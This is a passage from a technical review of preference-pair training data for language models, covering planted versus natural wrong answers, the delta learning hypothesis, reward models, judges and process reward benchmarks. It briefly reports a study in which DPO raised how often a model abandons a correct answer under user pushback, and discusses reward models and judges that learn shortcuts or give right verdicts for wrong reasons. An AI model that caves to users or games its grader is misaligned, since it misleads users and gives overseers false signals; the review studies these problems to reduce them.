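An error can be useful because it is plausible, whether or not the model being trained would make it. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tested this on multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on correct answers and another on wrong answers, then scored each option $a$ for a question $q$ by the difference:

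$$\text{score}(a) = \log p_{\text{right}}(a \mid q) - \log p_{\text{wrong}}(a \mid q)$$

On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, Mistral-7B scored 60.0% before training, 66.3% after SFT on correct answers and 81.2% after training on both correct and wrong copies. Much of the gain came from few examples, as increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 percentage points. SFT on correct answers had hardly lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones, which supports including wrong answers in training.

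The researchers then varied the wrong answers. Near misses, which are wrong answers that sound right, worked best. An example is "salt water" for a question asking which substance is a compound. Answers to other science questions came second, and even text from an unrelated test raised accuracy to about 70%, more than SFT achieved. Hamdan and Yuret suggest that the wrong answers bring out knowledge the model already has. Or the second copy may have learned how test writers phrase wrong options, which would help only on this kind of test. The two-copy model also can't easily write its own answers, so the result may not carry over to DPO.

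A planted error may not be a near miss in this sense. Both 32 and 46 differ from the correct answer, 36, by one digit, but only 46 is a plausible mistake, because it comes from a borrowing slip.

Lu, Zhu and Yu (2025), in *Hard Negative Sample—Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, looked for near misses among sampled solutions. Their checking program compares each solution with a reference and scores it for problems such as missing steps, contradictions and misused formulas. They selected wrong solutions that were close to correct and that the model had written with high confidence, then compared DPO on these with DPO on randomly chosen sampled pairs. They used three versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters:

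| Starting model | MATH, before | MATH, random pairs | MATH, near misses | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, random pairs | GSM8K, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 55.3 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| After SFT on mathematics | 65.2 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 76.3 | 77.1 | 80.1 |
| Specialised mathematics model | 76.2 | 75.3 | 77.7 | 83.4 | 84.0 | 86.2 |

Random pairs lowered the MATH score of all three models, although according to the paper's text they slightly improved the general model. Near misses beat random pairs by 2.4 to 3.0 points on MATH and by 1.6 to 3.0 on GSM8K. These scores are averages over several training runs, so a single lucky run is less likely to explain the difference.

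However, the researchers also gave some near-miss pairs more weight in the loss, so they changed two things at once. The weights favoured solutions the model was unsure about, while the selection favoured ones it was confident in. It is also unclear which model made the errors, because the paper describes the solutions both as samples from the trained model and as part of an existing dataset of another model's reasoning. The study had no group trained on planted errors, so it supports choosing wrong answers carefully but does not show where they should come from.

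### Training a model to write convincing wrong solutions

Di and colleagues went further and trained a model to produce plausible mistakes. The result falls between planted and natural errors, because the generator gets problems wrong on purpose but writes whole solutions instead of editing correct ones. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained it by GRPO with this reward:

$$R(y) = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda_r\, r_{\text{rm}}(y) + \lambda_c\, r_{\text{cot}}(y) & \text{valid format, wrong answer} \\ \lambda_c\, r_{\text{cot}}(y) & \text{valid format, right answer} \\ -1 & \text{invalid format} \end{cases}$$

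$r_{\text{rm}}$ is a reward model's score for the solution, and $r_{\text{cot}}$ is a judge's rating of its reasoning. Both run from 0 to 1, and $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_c$ set their weights. The highest reward therefore goes to a well-presented solution that looks right but ends in a wrong answer. The penalty for an invalid format stops the generator from taking shortcuts such as leaving out the final answer.

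The researchers trained the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss plus a term, $\lambda\,(r(y^{+}) + r(y^{-}))^2$, that pushes the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero. On pairs of right and wrong solutions to MATH problems, the reward model picked the right one 81.4% of the time, compared with 72.7% for GPT-4.1.

The generator's wrong solutions received reward model scores much closer to those of correct solutions than ordinary failures did, partly because the generator had been trained to raise those scores. According to a separate model that classified the errors, ordinary failures mostly contained faulty logic, while the generator's solutions more often relied on a false fact or a misapplied theorem.

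Di and colleagues then took three models that had already been through RLVR and trained them further with different kinds of wrong solution. The table gives the average score on five mathematics tests and two science tests. The paper's own averages are lower because they divide the sum of the seven scores by eight. These are recalculated:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
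| Before RLVR | 40.32 | 33.15 | 22.52 |
| RLVR | 45.06 | 36.73 | 28.03 |
| RLVR, then SFT on wrong solutions | 43.27 | 36.44 | 26.77 |
| RLVR, then DPO with sampled failures | 44.41 | 32.32 | 27.44 |
| RLVR, then DPO with a generator trained on a judge's ratings | 44.21 | 36.55 | 25.67 |
| RLVR, then DPO with convincing wrong solutions | 45.59 | 37.36 | 28.31 |

Convincing wrong solutions were the only kind that improved on RLVR for all three models, but only by 0.28 to 0.63 points, or 0.24 to 0.55 using the paper's averages. The 2.03% gain in the abstract matches the gap between convincing wrong solutions and SFT on wrong solutions for Qwen2.5-7B, not the gain over RLVR alone.

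Individual results varied widely. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 11.00% to 14.67% on the 2024 AIME, about one more problem out of 30, and gained 4.8 points on ARC-Challenge. But it lost 3.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Sampled failures lowered the average for every model, though one test, GPQA, accounts for much of the drop. The Qwen2.5-3B and Llama models both fell to exactly 21.21% on it, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This may reflect a problem with the format of their answers. Without GPQA, sampled failures would have raised Llama's average.

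Further experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, without RLVR, support the idea that plausibility matters. DPO with convincing wrong solutions raised the model's average on the mathematics tests from 33.28 to 34.53. When the generator's reward left out the reward model's score, the average after DPO was 32.32, lower than before training. When the generator's reward instead left out the requirement that the answer be wrong, the average was 26.99, probably because many of the rejected solutions were then correct.

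Di and colleagues did not train any model on solutions made by planting simple errors in correct ones, so their results don't show whether a specially trained generator produces better rejected answers than a program that changes a digit.

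## How much of the gain comes from one answer being right and the other wrong?

Models have improved on preference pairs that nobody checked for correctness, and even on pairs in which researchers deliberately marked the wrong answer as better. These results raise doubts about corrupting correct answers, which makes sense if a model learns from a pair because one answer is right and the other wrong.

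### Learning from two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the gain depends on the gap in quality between the two answers, which they call the delta. On this view, a pair can improve a model even if it can already write a better answer than the chosen one. SFT on that chosen answer would at best do nothing, because it teaches the model to imitate weaker work. Preference training instead pushes the model in the direction from the worse answer to the better one, and the model can end up writing better answers than either.

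In a toy experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, as the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Swapping the preference labels lowered the average to 1.1. DPO barely changed the average when both answers had three headings.

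The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the Tülu 3 model before preference training. The original Tülu 3 pairs came from strong models, with GPT-4o scoring the answers at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used a small model for every chosen answer and a still smaller one for every rejected answer. They checked none of them. The averages cover 11 benchmarks:

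| Source of the pairs | Chosen model, average | Trained model, average | Chosen model, GSM8K | Trained model, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 57.2 | – | 76.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 75.7 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 | – | 84.2 |

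The best pairs that were cheap to produce performed as well as the expensive ones. The large gains on MATH are weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because all three models that wrote the chosen answers were already better than the trained model on that test. GSM8K is a fairer test, because Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored almost ten points below the model it helped to train, yet its pairs raised that model's score by 3.8 points.

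Many of those pairs could not have had a right chosen answer and a wrong rejected one. The 0.5B model scores 39.2 on GSM8K. If the two models' successes were independent, about 40% of pairs on similar problems would have that combination, and 13% would have the reverse. In the rest, both answers would be right or both wrong. Models tend to fail on the same hard problems, so the true figure is probably below 40%.

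Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved until the average gap between the ratings of chosen and rejected answers reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Two datasets made the trained model worse. Both paired chosen answers from the 72B model with rejected answers from the 32B or 14B model. The researchers suspect that DPO was suppressing rejected answers that were much better than the trained model's own.

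They also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier described by a vector of weights. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosine similarities between the ideal weights and those of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Training on the teachers' contrasting labels helps if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 N$$

The left side grows with the gap between the teachers, even when both are weak. $N$ measures how much the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's errors. In many dimensions, random errors point in nearly unrelated directions, so $N$ is usually small. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs help the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Real teachers fit this random-error assumption less well, because two models can differ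 systematically in ways unrelated to quality.

### Open recipes that rely on the gap

Olmo 3 applies the idea directly. A development version of its 7B reasoning model averaged 70.3 after SFT. Further SFT on the chosen answers lowered this to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers paired with much worse ones raised it to 72.9. The contrast was therefore useful even though imitating the chosen answers was harmful. These answers were not weak like those in the Qwen experiment, since they came from a model that averaged 83.2.

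For the version that answers without long reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues first tried better answer generators and a better judge. The average score was 55.4, compared with 55.5 from their older data. They concluded that both answers in each pair had become too good. Adding weak models to the pool and using the lowest-scored answer as the rejected one raised the average to 57.4. Pairs from one large and one small model gave 57.6, and combining both kinds of pairs gave 60.4.

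Instella-MoE, a 2026 model, was trained on 150,000 of the Olmo 3 reasoning pairs. At first, it was less accurate after DPO than after SFT. Liu and colleagues fixed this by switching off the mechanism that balances work among the model's specialised subnetworks, because it had been changing which of them handled each token.

### All four combinations of right and wrong

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the role of correctness directly in *Decomposing the Delta*. They had Nemotron-4B write solutions to mathematics problems and sorted them by final answer. From the same 3,500 problems they built four datasets, one for each combination of right and wrong answers, and trained Nemotron-8B on each with DPO. The mathematics score averages seven tests. The STEM score covers MMLU-Pro, a broad test of expert knowledge, and TheoremQA, a set of questions about theorems in mathematics and science.

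| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Mathematics | STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | | about 71.1 | about 56.7 |
| Right | Wrong | 73.0 | 57.26 |
| Right | Right | between 71.9 and 73.0 | 56.72 |
| Wrong | Right | between 71.9 and 73.0 | 56.63 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 71.9 | 57.09 |

The STEM figure without DPO is the average of the model's separate scores on the two tests.

In mathematics, training on pairs with a right chosen answer and a wrong rejected one gained 1.9 points, while training on pairs with two wrong answers gained 0.8. By this comparison, having a right chosen answer accounts for 1.1 points, a little over half of the best gain. Lee and colleagues conclude that correctness contributes to the gain but doesn't dominate it, and they attribute much of the rest to the quality of the reasoning.

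The experiment doesn't establish that second claim. Correct solutions are probably better reasoned on average, so a pair that favors the wrong solution should usually teach the model to prefer worse reasoning as well as a worse answer. Yet these pairs also raised the mathematics score. When Geng and colleagues reversed the labels in a similar experiment, their model's average fell from 63.9 to 63.2. All four Nemotron datasets may share some benefit unrelated to the labels, such as practice with a certain length or format. A dataset with random labels would have tested this.

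Chance and selection could also explain part of the gains. The mathematics average gives each 30-question AIME test the same weight as the much larger GSM8K, so solving two more problems on one AIME test would raise the average by almost a point. Lee and colleagues kept the best checkpoint before training converged, which favours the trained models over the base model. They trained only one base model, which already scored 91.2 on MATH.

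In the STEM results, whether the rejected answer is wrong seems to matter more than whether the chosen answer is right. Scores averaged 0.5 points higher when the rejected answer was wrong, but only 0.13 points higher when the chosen answer was right. This fits the earlier finding that the rejected answer dominates DPO's updates, but eight more correct answers on TheoremQA's 800 questions would be enough to produce the half-point difference.

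### Five ratings of the reasoning

To measure differences other than correctness, the researchers had another language model, GPT-OSS-120b, rate solutions from 1 to 5 on five qualities. It rated each solution five times, and they averaged the results. The table shows the average gaps when the rejected answers came from s1-3B, a small reasoning model, and the chosen ones from larger models in the same family:

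| Rating | What earns a high score | s1-7B over s1-3B | s1-32B over s1-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Using the problem's numbers and conditions correctly | 1.06 | 1.71 |
| Strategy coherence | A plan that suits the problem | 0.92 | 1.76 |
| Step coherence | Steps that follow from one another | 0.96 | 2.00 |
| Computational precision | No arithmetic, algebra or sign errors | 0.85 | 1.67 |
| Signal-to-noise | Little repetition or digression | 0.53 | 1.21 |

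Every gap widened as the model generating the chosen answers improved. Mathematics scores hardly changed after DPO, perhaps because the trained model was already strong there, but STEM and programming scores rose. Lee and colleagues attribute the gains to the wider gaps in reasoning quality. But a stronger generator also produces different chosen answers, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the gap from the effect of better examples.

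For each rating, the researchers then trained on only the pairs with the largest gaps. The top 5,000 pairs worked about as well as all 16,500. On the harder mathematics tests, for example, training on the full set gave 60%, and training on each selection came within 0.65 points of that. Selecting by step coherence was the most consistent method, with the best or nearly the best results across sizes and subjects.

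Step coherence's lead over strategy coherence means little, because the top 1,000 pairs for the two ratings overlapped by 87.1%. Lee and colleagues also report no comparison with 5,000 randomly chosen pairs, which might have done just as well. The ratings are also related to correctness. A solution with an invalid step is more likely to end in a wrong answer, so choosing pairs by step coherence probably selects many in which the preferred answer is right and the other is wrong.

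### What else two generators teach

When one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, any habit that separates the two models predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how well. If a feature such as bold text appears in a share $p_c$ of chosen answers and $p_r$ of rejected ones, and the models write independently, a classifier that sees only this feature picks the chosen answer with accuracy

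$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If 80% of chosen answers and 30% of rejected ones contain bold text, a model can identify the chosen answer 75% of the time by picking the one with bold text and guessing when both or neither have it. Adding more data from the same two models doesn't reduce that accuracy.

The researchers trained a classifier on formatting features, excluding length, in answers to GSM8K problems. It ranked a chosen answer above a rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of generators and every time for another. They also trained OLMo-2-1B on preference pairs that used the same prompts but different answers. Pairs drawn from many models and ranked by a judge raised its average score on four tests by 4.80 points. Pairs from two models lowered it by 0.14 points on average across several choices of generator.

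This conflicts with the results of Geng and colleagues, whose two-model pairs matched the judged data on the larger OLMo-2-7B. The answers in the judged data were also ranked differently, so variety among the generators may not explain the whole gap. When Curci and colleagues increased the variety without a judge, three of four models improved more than they had with two generators, but the gains were still well below those from judged data.

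The difference between the chosen and rejected answers can teach a model unwanted behaviour as well as formatting. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often Olmo 3's 7B non-reasoning model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. The rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, although the training data contained almost no conversations in which a user disputes a fact. Training on only the pairs from one large and one small model gave 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels in those pairs gave 0.6%. The large model gives in 22.5 times as often as the small one. Removing up to 60,000 suspect pairs didn't help.

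### What a one-digit edit leaves out

Changing 36 to 32 in the baker's solution and recomputing the last step removes nearly all of these differences, leaving only an arithmetic error and its consequences. Both solutions follow the same plan, and their formatting doesn't help predict the label. Because the same author wrote nearly every word of both, they are also unlikely to differ much in character, such as in a tendency to agree with users.

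This makes the label clean, but the model can't learn from the pair how to choose a better plan or justify its steps. If those skills produced the wider gains in STEM and programming, digit edits wouldn't reproduce them. RISE doesn't settle how much a model can learn from a difference in correctness alone, since SFT without any wrong answers produced much of the same gain.

Papers also disagree about whether small gaps are a weakness. *G-Zero* (2026) argues that small gaps force a model to learn fine distinctions, whereas large ones are too easy and can destabilise training. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that small gaps worked poorly in conversation. They drew 200 answers per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored them with a reward model. When the preferred answer scored two standard deviations above the mean, a rejected answer one standard deviation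 above the mean gave a win rate of 34.63% on a chat benchmark. A rejected answer two standard deviations below the mean gave 48.18%, about three points more than pairing the best answer with the worst. But a small gap in a chat score differs from a small edit to a solution, where changing one digit can make a right answer wrong.

A developer could plant an error in the reasoning instead of the arithmetic and still keep the wording similar. For example, the corrupted baker's solution could ignore the 24 rolls already sold and divide all 60 by 4, giving 15 bags, which a verifier would reject. The rubric that Lee and colleagues gave their judge lists other errors that could be planted, including unjustified leaps and unsuitable theorems. Geng and colleagues suggested targeted corruptions as an easy source of useful gaps but left them for future work, and Lee and colleagues used only sampled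 answers. A direct test would pair the same correct solutions with digit edits, with planted reasoning errors and with a weaker model's attempts, then train the same model on each set.

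## What do reward models and judges learn from corrupted answers?

Corrupted pairs can also train a reward model. The Bradley-Terry loss falls as the original's score rises above the corrupted copy's, whatever the score depends on. The reward model may therefore learn to check the baker's subtraction, or it may learn a shortcut that ranks every training pair correctly without checking anything.

### Clues that give a corrupted answer away

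Some clues come from the numbers. A program that replaces every digit with a random one from 0 to 9 will sometimes write numbers like 07, which textbook solutions don't contain. A corrupted step with three two-digit numbers has at least one leading zero 27% of the time. A model that looks for leading zeros and otherwise guesses would identify the corrupted step in 64% of such pairs. More careful edits can leave similar traces. If the baker's second step ends in 35 instead of 36, the recomputed third step gives 8.75 bags, and school problems rarely have a fractional number of bags as the answer.

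Writing style provides other clues. When a language model rewrites one step of a textbook solution, it may use "*" where the other steps use "×", or explain more than they do. Curci and colleagues found that such habits also distinguish whole answers written by different models.

Unless the developer recomputes the later steps, an edit also clashes with the text after it, a clue that most natural errors lack.

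### Testing one answer at a time

A developer can look for such clues by training a classifier to predict whether an answer is labelled "chosen" or "rejected" from that answer alone, without the problem or the other answer in the pair. Half the answers have each label, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the classifier is more accurate than that on problems that weren't in its training data, the answers contain clues to their labels. With 2,000 test answers, the standard error is 1.1 points, so even 54% accuracy would be strong evidence of such clues.

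The result needs interpretation because some errors are visible without the problem. For example, 60 − 24 = 32 is false in any context, so a classifier that can subtract will beat chance by detecting real errors. It therefore makes sense to start with a classifier that can't do arithmetic, such as one that only counts words and characters. If this classifier beats chance, the pairs contain a shortcut. If only a capable language model does, the clue may be the error itself, but a reward model could still find it without reading the problem. That model might then accept 60 ÷ 4 = 15 bags, a true equation that ignores the 24 rolls already sold.

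The developer can neutralise a clue by adding it to the correct answers too. For example, a language model that rewrote the wrong steps can also reword some correct ones without changing the mathematics. A result at chance is reassuring, but it rules out only the clues this classifier can detect.

### Putting both authors on both sides

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) trains a reward model from expert solutions alone, without a verifier, and had to deal with a shortcut of this kind. The obvious method, labelling the experts' solutions as good and the language model's own attempts as bad, lets a reward model succeed by recognising who wrote each one.

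The researchers moved the model's attempts into the good group if the final answer matched the expert's, and they added corrupted expert solutions to the bad group. Both groups then contained solutions written by the model and by the expert. For GSM8K, a program corrupted the expert solutions by shifting numbers by small random amounts, swapping the final answer with an earlier number, or flipping arithmetic signs.

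They tested these changes on Qwen2.5-3B, alternating between training the reward model and the answering model. They call the comparison progressive, which suggests that each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Training data for the reward model | AUROC | Accuracy of one answer | Gain from picking the best of 16 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert solutions good, model's attempts bad | 62 | 31 | +4 | 8 |
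| Matching attempts moved to the good group | 77 | 56 | +8 | 22 |
| Shifted numbers added | 78 | 58 | +10 | 34 |
| Swapped numbers added | 84 | 56 | +15 | 27 |
| Flipped signs added | 85 | 56 | +18 | 31 |

The corruptions raised the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, from 77% to 85%. With all the corruptions included, the correlation between the reward and formatting features fell from 0.28 to 0.11. The answering model's own accuracy barely changed, but because of the better scoring, picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers now gave about 74% accuracy instead of 64%.

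Moving the matching attempts had a larger effect than all the corruptions together. Shifting numbers added only one point of AUROC, while swapping them added six. Swapping may have helped more because it uses only numbers already in the solution, so no unusual number reveals the error. But these results come from one small model on one dataset, and the order in which the researchers added the corruptions may have affected them.

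The reward model's calibration error, which measures the gap between its confidence and how often it is right, rose from 22 to 31. This matters to a developer who accepts every answer above a fixed score, but not to one who only picks the best of several answers, because picking depends on the order of the scores.

Fanconi and colleagues also tested whether the reward drops where a solution goes wrong. They took correct solutions, changed one number or operator in each, and looked for the sharpest fall in reward. In their best result, the fall was within seven tokens of the error in 86.1% of cases, but chance would give 56% because this version scored text in blocks of 15 tokens. A version that scored every token came within one token in 65.8% of cases, against 12.1% by chance. These results are strong, but the planted errors resemble the ones in training. The altered solutions also kept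 their original final answers, so the reward model could have relied on the mismatch between the error and the later text.

On verifiable tasks, checking answers directly works better than a learned reward of this kind. Training with a real answer check gave higher GSM8K accuracy than the best learned reward on all three models in the main experiment, by 1.2 to 3.2 points.

### Judging corrupted formal proofs

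Formal proofs can be used to test judges on pairs whose labels are certain. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics, a computer checks every step of a proof. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) pairs 250 correct Lean proofs of competition problems with wrong ones of five types, 50 of each. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model trained to prove theorems, wrote the correct proofs, and Claude Opus 4.5 produced or modified the wrong ones. Except for those written in Python, all the wrong proofs had valid syntax but failed Lean's check.

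Only the first type in the table is made by editing a correct answer. The scores measure how often a model picked the correct proof in both orders of the pair, so random guessing would give 25%. Selene and CompassJudger are judges trained on preference data, and Gödel-Prover is a model trained to write Lean proofs.

| Wrong proof | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Selene-1-70B | CompassJudger-14B | Gödel-Prover-V2-32B |
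|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proof with one small change | 46 | 26 | 44 | 28 | 8 |
| Failed proof with comments defending it | 52 | 40 | 44 | 34 | 28 |
| Python code instead of a proof | 72 | 38 | 96 | 100 | 46 |
| New proof with typical model mistakes | 50 | 46 | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| New proof, long and elaborate | 60 | 36 | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| Average | 56.0 | 37.2 | 44.4 | 35.2 | 24.4 |
| Average without Python | 52.0 | 37.0 | 31.5 | 19.0 | 19.0 |

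The averages are recalculated from the five types. The paper reports averages of 59.8% for Opus and 39.7% for GPT-5.2, which correspond to 234 pairs instead of 250. With 50 pairs of each type, a score near 50% has a standard error of 7 points.

Ulusan and colleagues conclude that training on preferences is better preparation for judging proofs than training to prove theorems. Much of the evidence comes from the Python pairs. These fail the one-answer test completely, because anyone who recognises Python can reject the wrong answer without reading the theorem. Without those pairs, CompassJudger and Gödel-Prover have the same average, though Selene keeps a clear lead.

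CompassJudger picked the correct proof over the long, elaborate one 2% of the time, far below chance. The order of the proofs explains some of the low scores in the study. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, for example, chose the correct proof 94.9% of the time when it came first and 9.8% when it came second. But CompassJudger gave the same verdict in both orders for 76% of all pairs, choosing the correct proof in 35.2% of all pairs and the wrong one in about 41%.

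Opus was the best judge overall, but the way the researchers built the pairs may have helped it. In the last two types, DeepSeek's prover wrote the correct proof and Opus wrote the wrong one, so Opus could have recognised its own writing. Opus did worst on the small edits, where the prover wrote almost all of both proofs. This could also be because small edits are harder to spot, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

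Lean can check whether a proof is valid, so a developer who has it doesn't need a judge for that. The researchers want reward models that can give partial credit to failed proofs, so that a prover can learn from problems it never solves. But every pair in the benchmark contains a correct proof, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can tell a nearly correct proof from a hopeless one.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

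A judge that writes out its reasons gives the developer more to check than a single score, but those reasons can be bad even when the verdict is right. In the baker's pair, a judge might correctly prefer the original but say its layout is clearer, although the two layouts are identical.

Chen and colleagues designed RightDiff to prevent this. The judge lists the differences between two answers and marks each as material or immaterial. It turns the material ones into criteria, compares the answers on each criterion and then gives a verdict. The training pairs came from four datasets, including Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains planted bugs. A larger model wrote example judgments for supervised training. It wrote the criteria from the list of differences, without access to the answers, so that it couldn't tailor the criteria to an answer it already preferred.

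The researchers then used reinforcement learning. They tested an 8-billion-parameter judge on human comparisons that came with written reasons, from which another model had compiled reference reasons:

| Training | Right verdicts (%) | Reference reasons found (%) | Right verdict without matching reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 74.5 | 68.3 | 10.8 |
| Reward for the verdict alone | 75.1 | 54.1 | 22.5 |
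| Reward for verdict plus reasons | 75.8 | 71.4 | 9.8 |
| Reward for verdict times reasons | 77.7 | 79.6 | 4.6 |

Rewarding only the verdict barely improved accuracy and doubled the rate of right verdicts with the wrong reasons. It also lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 71.8% on RM-Bench, a benchmark in which the worse answer may have the more polished style. The final version of RightDiff uses this reward:

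$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{verdict is right}] \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{(i,j)} s_{ij}$$

$K$ is the number of reference reasons for the pair, and $s_{ij}$ measures, from 0 to 1, how well the judge's reason $i$ matches reference reason $j$. Because of the multiplication, good reasons earn nothing if the verdict is wrong. Each reason can match only one reference, so a vague remark can't earn credit several times. Only the first $K$ reasons count; without that limit, the judge listed 8.1 reasons per pair instead of 3.3.

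A companion paper by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, uses a different method called STEP-GRM. A second, smaller model is given the problem, both answers and a single criterion, but not the main judge's verdict, and chooses one of the answers or a tie. The main judge earns a reward for agreeing with the smaller model on each criterion, which discourages the judge from declaring its preferred answer better on every criterion. The baker's two solutions, for example, should tie on layout and clarity and differ only in arithmetic. Training also uses reference criteria to guide what the judge looks for.

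Rewarding only the verdict raised verdict accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered accuracy on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. STEP-GRM raised both, to 76.7% and 65.8%, though it still got about a third of the criteria wrong. Without its reward for agreeing on each criterion, its accuracy on the criteria was only 56.5%.

In both papers, Qwen models helped produce the reference material for both training and testing, so some of the improvement may come from learning how Qwen models describe differences. Corrupted code was only one of the four data sources, so these experiments don't show whether planted errors make bad reasons more or less common.

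### Finding the first error in real solutions

Locating an error is a stricter test than picking the better of two answers, because a clue that only separates whole answers doesn't show where the error is. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,400 solutions that 12 language models had written to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiads. The errors are the models' own rather than deliberately inserted. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first error, if there was one, and the researchers discarded solutions on which no three annotators agreed. The benchmark's F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, so a model can't do well by calling everything correct.

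| Model | Source of step labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | Sampled continuations | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| RLHFlow-Mistral-8B | Sampled continuations | 50.4 | 33.4 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | – | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
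| o1-mini, prompted | – | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The process reward models with synthesized labels did poorly, especially on the harder problems. Their labels come from sampled continuations, which Setlur and colleagues also used to find critical steps. Zheng and colleagues point out that these labels depend on the model that writes the continuations. The labels can also be wrong, because a model may reach the right answer despite a bad step. The model trained on human labels did much better, though it also started from a different base model.

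Planted errors have neither of these problems, since the developer knows which step is wrong, so the poor results in ProcessBench are not evidence against corruption. The weakness of planted errors is that they are artificial, whereas sampled continuations label steps that a model actually wrote.

However, they point to a problem with the correct half of the pair. Among solutions with the right final answer, annotators found errors in 3.5% for GSM8K and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, the hardest set. A developer who plants an error in such a solution may label an earlier, natural error as a correct step. Matching the final answer is therefore a reasonable way to filter solutions to school problems but a poor one for olympiad problems.

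Later work has improved on labels from continuations. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports consistently higher ProcessBench scores with labels based on the statistical link between a step and the known answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports gains of 8 to 14 points over a prompted judge. But human labels still seem to help. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained on automatically guessed step labels scored very low, and the best model was trained on many additional step labels.

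In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model in two stages. For the first, they put errors into correct solutions and had a stronger model analyse each step. After this stage, their 4-billion-parameter model scored 72.3 on ProcessBench. The second stage, reinforcement learning on difficult human-labelled examples, raised this to 74.3, and a 14-billion-parameter version reached 75.8. The abstract reports a lead of 5.4 points over strong baselines, but the lead over GenPRM-7B, the best comparable model in the paper's table, is 1.5 points.

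A model can therefore learn to find natural errors from training that starts with planted ones. It is less clear how much the planted errors contributed, because the model also learned from the stronger model's written analyses and reads the later steps before judging each one. On ProcessBench, the 14-billion-parameter model still scores well below o1-mini, a 2024 model that is the newest proprietary one in the comparison. It scores higher than o1-mini, 74.6 to 68.8, on PRMBench, a benchmark built largely by having a language model plant errors in correct solutions.

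## How do these pairs differ from human preferences?

The label on a corrupted pair means something different from the label on a human comparison, even though the two look the same in a dataset and the training loss treats them alike. In the baker's pair, the label means that one solution is correct and the other contains an error. When a person compares two solutions that both correctly end in 9 bags, the choice may depend on clarity, length, tone or how useful the explanation would be to a child learning division.

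| | Human comparison | Corrupted pair |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the label | Someone preferred this answer | This answer is correct and the other is not |
| Main sources of error | Disagreement, oversights, misleading style | Harmless edits, originals that were already wrong |
| Qualities involved | Several, with unknown weights | Correctness |
| Answers compared | Usually two separate attempts by models | A correct answer and an altered copy |

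### How reliable is a human label?

Training on human comparisons assumes that annotators have a preference, that the question captures it, and that combining many responses cancels out the errors. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) questions the first two assumptions. It cites decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed a preference on the spot from whatever seemed relevant. Annotators may also interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

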